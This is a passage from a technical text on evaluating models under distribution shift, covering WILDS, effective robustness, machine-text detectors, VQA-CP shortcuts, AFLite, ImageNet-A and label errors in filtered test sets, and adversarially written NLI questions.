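The in-distribution column needs to account for how hard the new data is. Suppose a model trained to find wheat heads in European fields does badly in North America. The fields might look different, but wheat might also grow more densely there, which makes the heads harder for any model to find. Comparing European scores with North American ones would mix the two effects. Koh and colleagues therefore train a second model on a mixture of old and new data and test both models on the same new images. If the second model does well, the images are not too hard, and the first model's shortfall comes from the shift.

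They used this comparison for the wheat and for both sets of satellite images. The hospital row compares scores on slides from different hospitals, so part of the 22.9-point gap could reflect harder slides. The wildlife row also compares scores on different photographs, but the cameras were divided at random between training and test, so neither group should be much harder.

WILDS includes only shifts that cause a large drop in performance. Koh and colleagues list other realistic shifts they examined but left out because performance hardly dropped, including road scenes from new locations and product reviews from new categories and later years. The benchmark therefore shows that a change of hospital or camera can greatly reduce performance, but it can't be used to estimate how often such changes do. If a model has to work in a new city, its performance might drop sharply, as it did on the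 wheat data, or hardly at all, as it did on the road scenes.

Training methods designed for distribution shift mostly failed to close the gaps. Arjovsky and colleagues' method, invariant risk minimization, scored 15.1 on the wildlife photographs, compared with 31.0 for ordinary training. The clearest success was on the toxic comments, where training for the worst-performing group raised that group's accuracy from 56.0 to 70.0 percent.

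### Predicting shifted accuracy from ordinary accuracy

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to find out whether any training method makes models more robust, as distinct from more accurate. To illustrate the difference, they imagine one model that scores 80 percent on the ordinary test and 75 percent on a shifted one, and another that scores 90 and 76 percent. The second model is more accurate on both tests, but its score drops 14 points under the shift, compared with only 5 for the first.

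Among the 78 models with no special robustness training, ordinary accuracy predicted shifted accuracy remarkably well. After a transformation that stretches the scale near 0 and 100 percent, a straight line accounted for practically all the variation between models on ImageNet-V2 (an r² of 1.00) and 95 percent of it on ObjectNet. Taori and colleagues therefore define a model's effective robustness as its distance above the line:

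ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is model f's accuracy on the ordinary test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test, and β(x) is the shifted accuracy that the line predicts for a model with ordinary accuracy x. Recht and colleagues' formula predicts 68.6 percent on ImageNet-V2 for a model with 80 percent on ImageNet. If that model scored 70 percent on ImageNet-V2, its effective robustness would be 1.4 points.

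By this measure, the robustness methods of the time helped little with shifts between datasets. Resistance to artificial corruptions such as blur and noise was only weakly correlated with effective robustness on ImageNet-V2 (r = 0.24). Training on far more data helped slightly in several cases. In the best case on ImageNet-V2, it reduced the drop in accuracy from 8.6 to 7.5 points, but one model trained on 300 million images showed no improvement.

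Recht and colleagues offer a simple account of how such a line could arise, without claiming that it is the true one. Give each image a difficulty τ, drawn from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and give each model a skill s. Let the probability of a correct answer be Φ(s − τ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of a standard normal variable. Averaged over all images, the model's accuracy is

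Φ( (s − μ) / √(σ² + 1) )

If we apply Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, to each model's accuracies on two test sets and plot one against the other, every model falls on the same straight line.

This account is also a reason for some caution about the slope of 1.11. If the new images are uniformly harder, so that every model moves down by 0.4 on the transformed scale, a model with 80 percent accuracy falls to about 67 percent and one with 60 percent falls to about 44. The better model loses 13 points and the weaker one 16, which gives a slope of about 1.14 even though neither is especially robust. Harder images alone could therefore produce a slope like the one Recht and colleagues interpret as a sign that robustness improves with accuracy.

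The linear relation between accuracy on the ordinary test and accuracy on the shifted one helps in choosing between models, because the model that scores best on the first will usually also score best on the second. It is less helpful for estimating risk, because each shift has its own line, and finding the line for a new hospital requires labeling data from that hospital and testing several models on it.

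These studies tested models from 2020 and earlier, so their accuracies don't show how current models would score. The relation is also less general than the fit on ImageNet-V2 suggests. In WILDS, the standard deviation across repeated training runs of the toxic-comment classifier was 0.1 points for average accuracy but 3.6 points for accuracy on the worst group. On ImageNet-A, a set of images that an earlier model got wrong, the line bends sharply. OODSelect, a method that searches existing test data, finds subsets on which the relation breaks down. In the 2025 *ODP-Bench* results, agreement methods, which rely on a similar line, failed on tissue images from a new hospital. It would be unwise to assume that the relation holds for a medical model because it held for photographs of household objects.

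### Detectors of machine-written text

Schools and publishers use detectors to decide whether a person or a language model wrote a text. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking AI-Generated Text Detection*, trained a detector starting from RoBERTa, a language model released in 2019. They used MAGE, a collection of human and machine-written texts from ten domains, such as news, Yelp reviews and stories. They held out each domain in turn, trained the detector on the other nine and tested it on the one held out, then pooled the results over all ten.

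Of the 5,000 human-written texts in these tests, the detector gave 3,019, or 60.4 percent, a probability of at least 0.95 of being machine-written. It gave 99.4 percent of all the texts a probability below 0.05 or above 0.95, but only 69 percent of these high-confidence classifications were correct. Nearly all the mistakes were human texts labelled as machine-written.

The problem was largely invisible in a common summary measure, the AUROC, which averaged 0.934. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen machine-written text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen human one, so 1 is perfect. If every human text in a new domain scored 0.97 and every machine-written text scored 0.99, the AUROC would be 1, but a teacher who flagged everything above 0.95 would accuse every honest student. With the threshold set so that only 1 percent of human texts were flagged, the detector caught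 58.8 percent of the machine-written texts on average, compared with 80.1 percent on familiar domains. To set that threshold correctly, the teacher would need human-written texts from the new domain.

This experiment isolates the cause better than ObjectNet does, because the same language models produced the machine-written texts in every domain. A domain still combines topic, length and style, so we cannot tell which of these caused the detector's errors. Results also varied a lot between domains. At the 1 percent setting, the detector caught 86.6 percent of machine-written texts in a set of online debates but only 27.4 percent in a set of news stories.

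A shift that changes more things does not necessarily lower the catch rate more. Shen and colleagues trained a detector on all of MAGE and tested it on HC3, an older collection with different topics and a different language model. It caught 89.6 percent of the machine-written texts at the 1 percent setting. But a detector trained on academic peer reviews caught 99.9 percent of machine-written reviews and 3.4 percent of the machine-written texts in MAGE. Adapting the MAGE detector with ten labelled examples of each kind from the new domain, and combining the result with the original, raised the average catch rate on unseen domains from 58.8 to 69.0 percent.

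The 60.4 percent figure gives all ten domains equal weight, so it isn't the share of honest students that a particular school would wrongly accuse. The figure is still a strong reason for a school to test the detector on its own students' work before relying on it.

### Scores that exploit the split

A shifted test can stop measuring generalisation once developers know how its builders made the shift. Teney, Kafle and colleagues (2020), in *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing*, found this in visual question answering, where a model answers a question about an image. Models can often guess the answer without the image. For example, most questions of the form "Is there a … in the image?" have the answer yes.

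The benchmark VQA-CP was meant to catch such guessing. Its builders grouped the questions in an existing dataset by opening words and answer, then assigned each group at random to training or test. If most training questions with a particular opening have the answer "yes", most test questions with that opening have the answer "no". This penalises a model that repeats the common training answer, but it also rewards a model that gives the less common one.

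Teney and colleagues tested some deliberately useless methods to show how large the reward is. One ignored the image and guessed at random, favouring answers that were rare in training for that type of question. Another used an ordinary trained model but excluded its top-ranked answer.

| Method | Yes/no questions, shifted test | Number questions, shifted test | Yes/no questions, familiar data |
|---|---|---|---|
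| Best published results they compared | 72.8% | 31.1% | not reported |
| Ordinary trained model | 43.0% | 12.2% | 79.5% |
| Same model, preferred answer forbidden | 82.4% | 27.6% | 44.1% |
| Random guessing, rare answers favoured | 83.3% | 49.3% | 55.4% |

Random guessing beat every published method in the comparison on both types of question, though it got almost none of the open-ended questions right.

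Most of the published methods exploited VQA-CP's construction less openly, and some of their developers may not have realised it. VQA-CP has no official validation set, so almost all the developers tuned their models on the test set, which favours any setting that happens to invert the answers. They also checked performance on familiar data only after retraining on the original, more balanced dataset. This hid the loss of performance on familiar data, because inverting the training answers has little effect when those answers are balanced.

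Teney and colleagues propose mostly simple remedies. Researchers should test the same trained model on both shifted and familiar data, holding out 8,000 training examples for the familiar test, and concentrate on the open-ended questions, where guessing rarely works. Builders of new benchmarks should include several types and degrees of shift and report the results separately, so that no single trick improves all of them. They could also include pairs of examples in which a change to the image or question should change the answer. WILDS already addresses the tuning problem by providing validation data with its own shift. Its wildlife validation photographs come from cameras used for neither the training data nor the test data.

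The objection is most serious for tests that re-sort one dataset by a simple rule, because a developer could invert the rule. A test set from a new hospital has no such rule. But developers can tune on any public test set, and Teney and colleagues argue that this does more harm when the test is shifted, because the settings that suit the shifted data may be very different from those that suit the training data. So although years of reuse did little visible damage on ImageNet, the same may not be true of shifted test sets.

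### When the training data are unknown

An evaluator who calls a test set out-of-distribution has to know what was in the training data. That was easy for models trained only on ImageNet. It was harder for some of the models in Taori and colleagues' comparison, whose training data included a billion Instagram images or Google's internal collection of 300 million images. It may be impossible for a model trained on an undisclosed copy of much of the web.

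If the training data include the test examples, the model may have memorised the answers, and its score is weak evidence of how it will perform on new cases. A popular dataset of bird photographs, for example, turned out to overlap with ImageNet. Barbu and colleagues tried to prevent such overlap with ObjectNet by forbidding anyone to train on its images and putting a one-pixel red border around each one, so that people can find copies with a reverse image search. The border helps little when a dataset is undisclosed, because outsiders cannot search it.

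If the training data include similar examples but not the same ones, such as other people's photographs of upside-down chairs, the score is still a fair measure of how well the model recognises upside-down chairs, but it is no longer evidence that the model can handle a kind of input it has never seen. Taori and colleagues found small gains from larger datasets, possibly because the models learned something more general, or possibly because they just saw more of what the shifted tests contain. The difference matters a great deal to someone who expects inputs that nobody has thought of yet, though not to someone who only wants to use the model on upside-down chairs.

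Collecting new test data after a model's training has ended rules out exact copies of training examples, but not similar ones. It can also make the labels less reliable. Shen and colleagues treat academic peer reviews as reliably human-written only up to 2022, because reviewers may have used a language model after that. Authorship is therefore least certain for the reviews that are too recent to be in a new detector's training data.

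## Test sets filtered to keep what models get wrong

A good model gets many examples right even in a test set from a new source, some of them by using shortcuts. Adversarial filtering removes the examples that one or more chosen models (the filter models) get right. The rationale is that a shortcut works only on examples where the shortcut feature goes with the correct answer, so once those examples are gone, a model should need the intended skill to do well.

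Designing VQA-CP required knowing that a question's opening words were a shortcut. A filter can remove examples that depend on a shortcut nobody has noticed, but it only checks whether the model's answer matches the label. It therefore also removes examples that the model got right through skill, and it keeps examples that the model answered correctly but whose labels are wrong.

### How AFLite works

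Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, studied a filtering algorithm called AFLite. One of the datasets they filtered was SNLI, which contains about 550,000 pairs of sentences. The task is to say whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. With their settings for SNLI, the algorithm goes as follows:

1. Train a language model, RoBERTa, on a random tenth of the data. Use it to turn every remaining pair into a list of numbers, called a representation, and set the first tenth aside.
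2. Pick 50,000 of the remaining pairs at random, train a linear classifier on their representations, and use it to predict the labels of all the other pairs. Do this 64 times with a new random selection each time.
3. Give each pair a predictability score, which is the share of the predictions made for it that were correct. Predictions count only from rounds in which the pair was not in the training selection.
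4. Remove the 10,000 pairs with the highest scores, or fewer if fewer than 10,000 have a score of at least 0.75.
5. Go back to step 2 with the pairs that are left. Stop when fewer than 10,000 pairs reach 0.75, or when the dataset has shrunk to a chosen minimum size.

Repeated filtering matters because each removal changes what the next classifiers can learn. When Le Bras and colleagues filtered only once, with a single model, RoBERTa scored 72.1 percent on the resulting set. It scored 62.6 percent on a set of the same size produced by the full procedure.

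The quantity that AFLite tries to minimise is the average accuracy of such classifiers on examples outside their training selection:

R(S) = (1/|S|) Σ_{i∈S} p_i

S is the set of examples that remain, |S| is their number, and p_i is the probability that a classifier trained on a random selection of examples excluding i predicts the label of i correctly. Finding the subset with the lowest R would require comparing exponentially many subsets. But because R is an average over examples, removing those with the highest p_i is a reasonable approximation.

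Examples that a linear classifier gets right may still require real understanding. The classifier can only add up weighted features, but those features come from a RoBERTa model that has already had some training on the task. If RoBERTa reached an answer by legitimate means, its representation may contain that answer, and a linear classifier can extract it.

Le Bras and colleagues first tested AFLite on artificial data with a known shortcut. The points lay in concentric rings that determined their class, so no straight line could separate the classes. The researchers then added features that revealed the class for 75 percent of the points. With the rings far apart, filtering reduced a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5 percent to 50.7 percent, about chance. The accuracy of a classifier able to draw curved boundaries fell only from 97.0 to 90.7 percent. The filter worked as intended here.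 With the rings close together, the second classifier's accuracy fell further, from 83.8 to 70.7 percent.

On SNLI, the strictest filtering left 92,000 training pairs. The table compares accuracy on the full dataset, the filtered data and a random sample of the same size as the filtered data.

| | Full data | Random selection | Filtered data |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 88.3% | 62.6% |
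| RoBERTa, given only the second sentence | 72.0% | 70.4% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 88.1% | 77.8% |

The second row is good evidence that the filter removed a real shortcut. A model given only the second sentence has no basis for determining whether it follows from the first, and can use only its wording. The model's remaining advantage over random guessing may come partly from an imbalance in the filtered data, which contain many more "neither" pairs than contradictions.

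The bottom row is less encouraging because people lost about ten points, even though they don't need the shortcuts that the filter targets. Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may also remove genuinely easy examples. Doubtful labels could also contribute to the drop. In one pair that they print as an example of what AFLite keeps, the first sentence describes an older gentleman speaking at a podium and the second describes a man giving a speech. The official label is "neither", but many readers would say that the second sentence follows from the first.

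Training models on the filtered data also tests whether filtering weakens shortcuts. HANS is a test set for models that assume one sentence follows from another whenever the two share enough words. On one type of HANS question, a model trained on 182,000 filtered pairs got 46.3 percent right, compared with 28.2 percent for a model trained on all of SNLI and 19.6 percent for one trained on 182,000 random pairs. On several other tests, the filtered data gave no clear advantage over the full data. AFLite therefore seems to weaken some shortcuts, but filtered datasets still contain them.

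### ImageNet-A and ImageNet-O

AFLite discards the easiest examples and keeps those of middling difficulty, whereas Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, kept only the hardest. For their first test set, ImageNet-A, they chose 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 categories so that confusing any two would be an egregious mistake, like calling a Persian cat a candle, rather than a minor one, like mixing up two similar breeds of terrier.

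The photographs had matching user tags and came from Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo, and iNaturalist, a website for sharing wildlife observations. ImageNet's own test set had too few images, and the first round of filtering would have left some categories empty. The filter models were two versions of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. One had extra training on the 200 categories, and the other could choose only among those 200 of its usual 1,000 answers.

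Each model classified ten crops of every photograph. The researchers deleted a photograph if either model classified any crop correctly or gave the correct category a probability above 15 percent. They then kept at most 15 examples of any one confusion, because a few confusions, such as Persian cat and lynx, would otherwise have dominated the set. Finally, they chose by hand which of the remaining photographs to publish.

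Hendrycks and colleagues started with 81,413 photographs of dragonflies. The filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions reduced these to 1,452, and manual selection left 80. The complete set has 7,500 images. They estimate that the graduate students who worked on it can classify about 90 percent of the images correctly.

The second test set, ImageNet-O, is for out-of-distribution detection. It contains 2,000 images that belong to none of ImageNet's 1,000 categories but that a ResNet-50 confidently assigns to one. It includes pictures of Tyrannosaurus rex, for example, which is not an ImageNet category, although triceratops is. The images come from ImageNet-22K, a larger collection gathered in the same way, so a detector cannot succeed just by noticing a different style of photograph.

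Hendrycks and colleagues mixed these 2,000 images with ordinary ones and measured the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the images a detector ranks as most anomalous are the foreign ones. Random guessing would give 16.7 percent. Flagging images on which the classifier had low confidence gave 16.2 percent for a ResNet-50 and 24.8 percent for a vision transformer, a much newer type of network. These detectors were close to useless on images chosen to fool one of them, though they might still do well on images that differ more from the ordinary ones.

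Most classifiers of the period scored at least 90 percent on ordinary photographs of ImageNet-A's 200 categories. A newly trained ResNet-50 scored 2.17 percent on ImageNet-A, so the original errors were not specific to one training run. Most popular remedies helped little. Training on deliberately perturbed images lowered the score to 1.68 percent, and the best way of varying the training images raised it to 7.3 percent. Ten times as much training data raised it to 11.4 percent, and changes to the network's design raised it to as much as 28.2 percent.

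Training on ImageNet-A itself did not help either. Hendrycks and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on 80 percent of the images, but it still scored below 2 percent on the other 20 percent. This suggests that the images do not share a single difficulty that a little more training would fix.

### Texture, background and overgeneralisation

After looking at tens of thousands of candidate images, Hendrycks and colleagues described several tendencies in the classifiers that seemed to cause the errors, including a heavy reliance on colour and texture. One classifier confidently labelled another object a banana, but gave the correct answer once the colours were changed.

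The models also treated common backgrounds as if they were the object, associating wood with nails, snow with shovels, leafy branches with capuchin monkeys, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. They applied categories too broadly, labeling thin lines radiating from a point as a harvestman (a long-legged relative of spiders) and a tricycle as a bicycle. Their labels for different images of a swimming alligator included cliff, lynx and fox squirrel.

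These observations are useful as hypotheses about failure regions. The researchers intervened only in the banana case, where they changed the colour and left everything else the same. The other observations come from looking at errors, sometimes with heatmaps that highlight the parts of an image that influenced the answer.

ImageNet-A cannot be used to measure how often a habit such as associating feeders with hummingbirds causes errors, because its filter removed the images that were classified correctly. Suppose a classifier sees 1,000 photographs of empty hummingbird feeders and calls 20 of them hummingbirds. A filtered set could include only those 20, so every feeder in it would lead to a mistake, although the true rate is 2 percent. To test whether feeders are a failure region, an evaluator would have to collect photographs of feeders without regard to how the classifier labels them.

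### Labour and age

In the dragonfly category, about one downloaded photograph in a thousand ended up in ImageNet-A. Deleting most of the others took only computing time, but the last step, in which people reviewed the remaining images, was slow. Basart (2021) writes in *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks*, a dissertation that includes this work, that the team might review over 1,000 images for a single category. If the average category required half as many, the team would have reviewed 100,000 images across the 200 categories.

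Ordinary crowd workers would have struggled with this job, since many photographs contain objects from more than one category and a worker would have to know all the categories to notice. So graduate students memorised the categories and spent several months on the two sets. According to Basart, they looked for photographs with a single, recognisable object of the intended category. They could have found hundreds more usable photographs of dragonflies with more time.

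The resulting test set is fixed once published, and later classifiers do much better on it. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, tested 103 image classifiers on a random sample of 600 images from ImageNet-A, and the best got 91.5 percent right. The margin of error is about two points either way, so this is roughly the score that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for people. Differences among the best classifiers now depend on a few dozen images, some of which have wrong labels.

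ImageNet-A contains only images that two ResNet-50s got wrong around 2019. If a newer model has a weakness that ResNet-50 did not share, the filter removed the images that would have exposed it. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model no longer makes most of ResNet-50's mistakes on clear photographs of 200 kinds of object, but not that its failures have nearly gone. Some models might also score higher because they saw the photographs in training, since the photographs came from public websites and some current classifiers have trained on billions of images.

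Repeating the procedure with a newer filter model would produce a harder set but require more photographs. If the new model makes a tenth as many errors, the builders need to start with ten times as many photographs to get the same number of candidates.

### Dependence on the filter model

A filtered set is also biased against the model used to filter it. Suppose the filter model gets 10 of 100 images wrong, and a second model gets 15 wrong, including 5 of the same ones. On the 10 images kept, the filter model scores zero and the second model scores 50 percent, even though the second model is less accurate on the full 100. The set is also biased, though less severely, against any model that makes similar mistakes to the filter model.

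Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021) measured this effect in language tasks in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*. They adapted AFLite to filter only the test data, and applied it to two sentence-inference datasets (SNLI and the similar MNLI) and two sets of multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. They filtered each dataset separately with each of 18 language models, then scored all 18 on every resulting set.

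Stronger filter models made the tests harder for almost every model. On the full MNLI test, most of the models scored between 80 and 90 percent. When one of the strongest served as the filter, none scored above 45 percent, compared with about 33 percent for random guessing. So the filter found examples that are hard for models in general, which is its supporters' main claim.

The order of the models, however, depended on which model had done the filtering. Part of this is probably noise, because with a strong filter the scores on the two inference datasets fell mostly between 35 and 45 percent, and a few examples could move a model by several places. If 1,000 examples remained, random variation alone could shift a score of 40 percent by three points either way. On the multiple-choice questions, where scores stayed further above chance, the stronger models still tended to score higher, though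 not in a consistent order.

Models that started from the same pretrained model as the filter typically dropped several places in the ranking, except for the weakest, which could not drop further. None rose, and noise cannot explain the pattern. Phang and colleagues found signs of a similar disadvantage in questions that people had written to defeat particular models. They recommend against measuring a dataset's difficulty with the model used to build it.

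Using several filter models at once might spread the handicap more evenly, but it would take more computing. It also would not stop people from disagreeing about many of the examples that remain. Five people had labelled each test example in SNLI and MNLI, and the official label is the one that at least three of them chose. Agreement was very high for the examples that AFLite removed in its first round, whichever model did the filtering. For the examples it kept, agreement was lower when the filter model was stronger.

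A three-to-two split among annotators could mean that the question is hard, that it is ambiguous or that the majority was wrong. If it is ambiguous or the majority was wrong, a model that gives the minority answer has not necessarily failed. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more labels for such examples and scoring models on how well they predict the spread of human answers. That would be more informative than accuracy, but few people deciding whether to use a system will pay for it.

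The 18 models are now old, and most belong to a single family of designs, but there is more recent evidence from images. ImageNet-Hard contains 10,980 pictures from several ImageNet-style datasets. Its builders used a version of CLIP, which matches images to text descriptions, as the filter model and kept the pictures it misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops. In Guo's comparison of 103 classifiers, that version of CLIP came last on ImageNet-Hard, behind even AlexNet from 2012. On ImageNet-A, a ResNet-50 came last.

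### Wrong labels among the survivors

When an image's label is wrong, a model that correctly names the object is marked wrong, so the image stays in the filtered test set. Guo measured how often labels are wrong in ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, which two groups of researchers have independently relabelled. In the newer relabelling, ReImageNet, people drew a box around every noticeable object and named it. By that standard, 11.1 percent of the original labels are wrong, usually because the object they name is not in the picture.

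Of the 103 classifiers, 67 learned from ImageNet's labels, 22 match images to text, and 14 were pretrained on much larger collections. Guo used 66 of those 67 for the main analysis, and all 66 got the same 1,892 images wrong. Excluding a few images where the annotators were unsure, 61 percent of those images had a wrong label.

A simple identity connects the two percentages. Let π be the share of wrong labels among all images, f the share of all images that survive the filter, and c the share of mislabelled images that survive it. Then the share of wrong labels among the survivors is

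θ = πc / f

With π at 11.1 percent, f at 3.8 percent and θ at 61 percent, c is about 21 percent. Of the 50,000 images, about 5,550 have a wrong label, and roughly 1,150 of these, or about one in five, survive the filter. Roughly 740 of the 44,450 or so correctly labelled images survive, or one in sixty. Most mislabelled images are removed because at least one of the 66 models gives the same wrong answer as the label, but they are still about twelve times as likely to survive as correctly labelled ones.

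The same arithmetic works for milder filters. In the table, the last two columns follow from the identity.

| Which images survive | Share of all images | Wrong labels among survivors | Mislabelled images that survive | Correctly labelled images that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 100% | 11.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Those that one ResNet-50 gets wrong | 23.5% | 27.6% | 58% | 19% |
| Those that at least 50 of 66 models get wrong | 11.5% | 42% | 43% | 7.5% |
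| Those that all 66 models get wrong | 3.8% | 61% | 21% | 1.7% |

A stricter filter removes both correctly and wrongly labelled images, but it removes the correctly labelled ones faster. Guo found that each time the number of remaining images halved, the share with wrong labels grew by a factor of about 1.4. A curve fitted to the 66 supervised classifiers predicted the results for the two other groups to within 2.4 percentage points on average. The curve was also tested on the four-model filter used to build ImageNet-D, a set of generated images. When that filter was applied to ImageNet's photographs, the predicted share of wrong labels was 41.5 percent and the measured share was 41.4 percent.

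The curve is less reliable on other images. For the ImageNet-V2 photographs that all 66 models got wrong, it predicted that 46 percent of the labels would be wrong, but human relabelling by another group put the figure at 67 percent. The strictest filters on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories, also kept more wrong labels than predicted. The general pattern is therefore much better supported than the factor of 1.4.

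Many of the correctly labelled images that pass the filter are also poor choices for a test set. Another 26 percent of the 1,833 clear cases contain several labelled objects, so a model may have named one of the others. Only 204 images, or 11 percent, show a single, correctly labelled object that none of the 66 models could name. Guo compares using a strict filter to running a tool that finds label errors and mistakenly keeping the images it flags. Ranking the images by the models' average confidence in the label, a common way to search for label errors, selected 77 percent of the same images.

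This makes renewing an old test set harder. Among AlexNet's mistakes, 18 percent involve a wrong label, compared with 42 percent for the most accurate of the 66 models. Someone who rebuilt ImageNet-A with a modern filter model would start with a larger share of mislabeled candidates than Hendrycks and colleagues did, and would have to check them more carefully.

Label errors affect some published sets more than others. About half of ImageNet-Hard's images come from ImageNet, so Guo could compare them directly with ReImageNet. For 32 percent of them, none of the answers the benchmark accepts was correct. For the other half, one volunteer judged a sample without knowing any model's predictions, and found wrong labels in 41 percent of the images they could decide. Some of these images come from ObjectNet, whose labels are based on how the photographs were taken, so the object may be unrecognisable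 rather than mislabelled. These errors remained after ImageNet-Hard's builders had removed 2,280 images with debatable labels. ImageNet-O has a related fault. Its images are supposed to fall outside ImageNet's categories, but Guo reports that an earlier inspection found something from those categories in a fifth of them.

ImageNet-A is the main counterexample. The same volunteer found wrong labels in 10 percent of the images they could judge (95 percent interval, 5 to 16 percent), which is no more than in ImageNet as a whole. When Guo applied a simplified version of ImageNet-A's automatic filter to ImageNet's own photographs of the same 200 categories, wrong labels rose from 6.5 to 24.1 percent. The published set has far fewer, and students also spent months selecting its images by hand. The two collections differ in other ways, but the most likely explanation is that the students' selection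 removed many wrong labels. Anyone who builds a test set this way with less manual selection should expect more of them.

The evidence for ImageNet-A is not strong, however. The volunteer could not decide on 60 of the 200 images, so the true share of wrong labels could be anywhere from 7 to 37 percent. The volunteer also accepted 4 of 14 labels that were known to be wrong, and correcting for such misses would raise the estimate to 14 percent.

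Correcting the labels also had little effect on the overall results for ImageNet-Hard. When Guo accepted only objects that ReImageNet's annotators had found, the best model's score on the ImageNet half rose from 64.3 to 65.3 percent, and no model in the top ten moved by more than two places. The score changed little because two larger corrections nearly cancelled out. About a quarter of the model's supposed errors were correct, and 13 percent of its supposed successes were wrong because it had agreed with a wrong label. The ranking is therefore fairly safe to use, but anyone who looked through the model's errors for a failure region would find that many of them were not errors.

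Some of the images that most models get wrong are correctly labelled and still hard. Guo took the 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 models got wrong and kept only the 444 for which both relabellings agreed that the picture shows its labelled object and nothing else from ImageNet's categories. The 36 or so classifiers not used in the filtering averaged 79 percent on all validation images, 22 percent on the 5,735 and 44 percent on the 444. The verified images are therefore difficult, but accuracy on them is about half of what it is on all validation images, whereas accuracy on the 5,735 is about a quarter.

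Guo's study is a recent single-author preprint, and other researchers cannot easily check it because Guo has not yet released the code and data. Guo also says that AI coding agents designed and ran the experiments under human direction. The two relabellings agree on whether a label is right for only 86 percent of ImageNet's images. Under the older one, 15.7 percent of labels are wrong overall, compared with 69 percent among the images that all 66 models missed. The exact figures may well change, but an increase this large under both relabellings is unlikely to be an artefact of either one.

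### Failure rates on selected cases

Even with perfect labels, a score on a filtered set would only measure how often a model fails on the selected cases. ResNet-50 fails on 98 percent of ImageNet-A, yet the filter kept only 8,925 of the 81,413 dragonfly photographs, or 11 percent. That 11 percent is not exactly ResNet-50's error rate on dragonflies, because the filter kept an image only if the model misclassified all ten crops and gave the correct answer a low probability. But it is a much better guide than 98 percent to how often the model would have failed on dragonfly photographs uploaded to iNaturalist.

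For any other model, the failure rate in use is

s × a + (1 − s) × b

where s is the share of inputs in use that would survive the filter, a is the model's failure rate on those, and b is its failure rate on all the others. Suppose that s is 11 percent and a new model fails on 10 percent of the survivors. If it fails on 1 percent of the other inputs, its overall failure rate is 2 percent. If it fails on 10 percent of them, its overall failure rate is 10 percent. The filtered set contains none of the other inputs, so it provides no information about b.

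The set is also an unreliable source for both s and a. The share s depends on exposure, and a fixed camera in a greenhouse will record a different mix of dragonflies from the one hobbyists choose to upload. The failure rate a applies to all survivors, but the published images are the clear, single-object photographs that students picked from them after a limit on repeated confusions had changed the mix.

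Builders could solve part of this problem with little extra work by publishing a random, labelled sample of the images they started with and the share that each filtering step kept. Evaluators could then estimate s and b for that pool. Without such a sample, a 40 percent failure rate on a filtered set is compatible with almost any failure rate in use.

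## Test questions written to defeat current models

People can build a hard test by writing new questions while they watch how a model answers, and keeping the ones it gets wrong. A writer who notices that the model often gets dates wrong can try a harder question about dates. Unlike filtering, which can only select from existing examples, this approach can find weaknesses that no existing dataset covers. But it takes a lot of skilled work, and a writer trying hard to defeat a model can easily produce a question whose official answer is wrong.

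### Adversarial NLI and Dynabench

Nie, Williams and colleagues (2020) built *Adversarial NLI* in this way. NLI stands for natural language inference, the same task as in SNLI. They collected the data in three rounds, each of which went roughly as follows:

1. A crowd worker receives a short passage and a target label, such as "contradiction", and writes a sentence to which that label applies.
2. The current model classifies the sentence straight away. If it gives the right label, the worker can try again.
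3. If the model is wrong, the worker explains why the target label is correct, and two other people check the example. A third settles any disagreement.
4. The researchers set aside some of the confirmed errors as test data. Everything else, including sentences that the model got right, becomes training data.
5. They train a stronger model on the enlarged data, and the next round begins against that model.

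| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model to defeat | BERT | RoBERTa | RoBERTa, with round 2 data |
| Sentences it seemed to get wrong | 29.7% | 16.6% | 17.5% |
| Errors that the checkers confirmed | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% |
| Average time per confirmed error | 199 seconds | 355 seconds | 284 seconds |

At the pace of round 2, collecting a thousand confirmed errors takes about 99 hours. The checking was essential because it removed more than a third of the apparent errors in round 1 and about half in the other two rounds. As with filtered test sets, faults in the questions account for a larger share of a model's apparent failures as the model improves.

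The middle rows are also more informative than the score on the finished test. BERT scores zero on the round 1 test by construction, but it failed on only 18 percent of the sentences that people wrote to defeat it. Neither figure measures its failure rate in ordinary use, where most people are not trying to make it fail.

Each round of training data helped mainly with its own round. A RoBERTa model trained on the older datasets and round 1 got 68.7 percent of the round 1 test right, but only 19.3 percent of the round 2 test. Adding the round 2 data raised its round 2 score to 44.3 percent, but it scored 20.4 percent on round 3. Random guessing would give about 33 percent. The low scores on the next round are partly an artefact, because those tests consist of sentences that very similar models had already got wrong.

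*Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021) turned this procedure into a permanent web platform. Anyone could try to fool the current model and check examples written by others. The platform began with four tasks: natural language inference, question answering, sentiment analysis and hate speech detection. Each benchmark was meant to keep being updated, but collection still happened in rounds because someone had to choose, train and install each new target model.

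### Training on the collected questions

If these questions expose real gaps in what a model has learned, training on them should improve the model in general. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* by randomly assigning crowd workers to write questions either with a model to defeat or without one. Without random assignment, the two sets of questions might have differed because different sorts of people chose to write them.

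Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial test sets, but worse on a varied set of question-answering datasets from other sources. Questions written to defeat a model therefore differ in distribution from other questions. Training on them may make a model better at handling hostile questioners but worse for other users.

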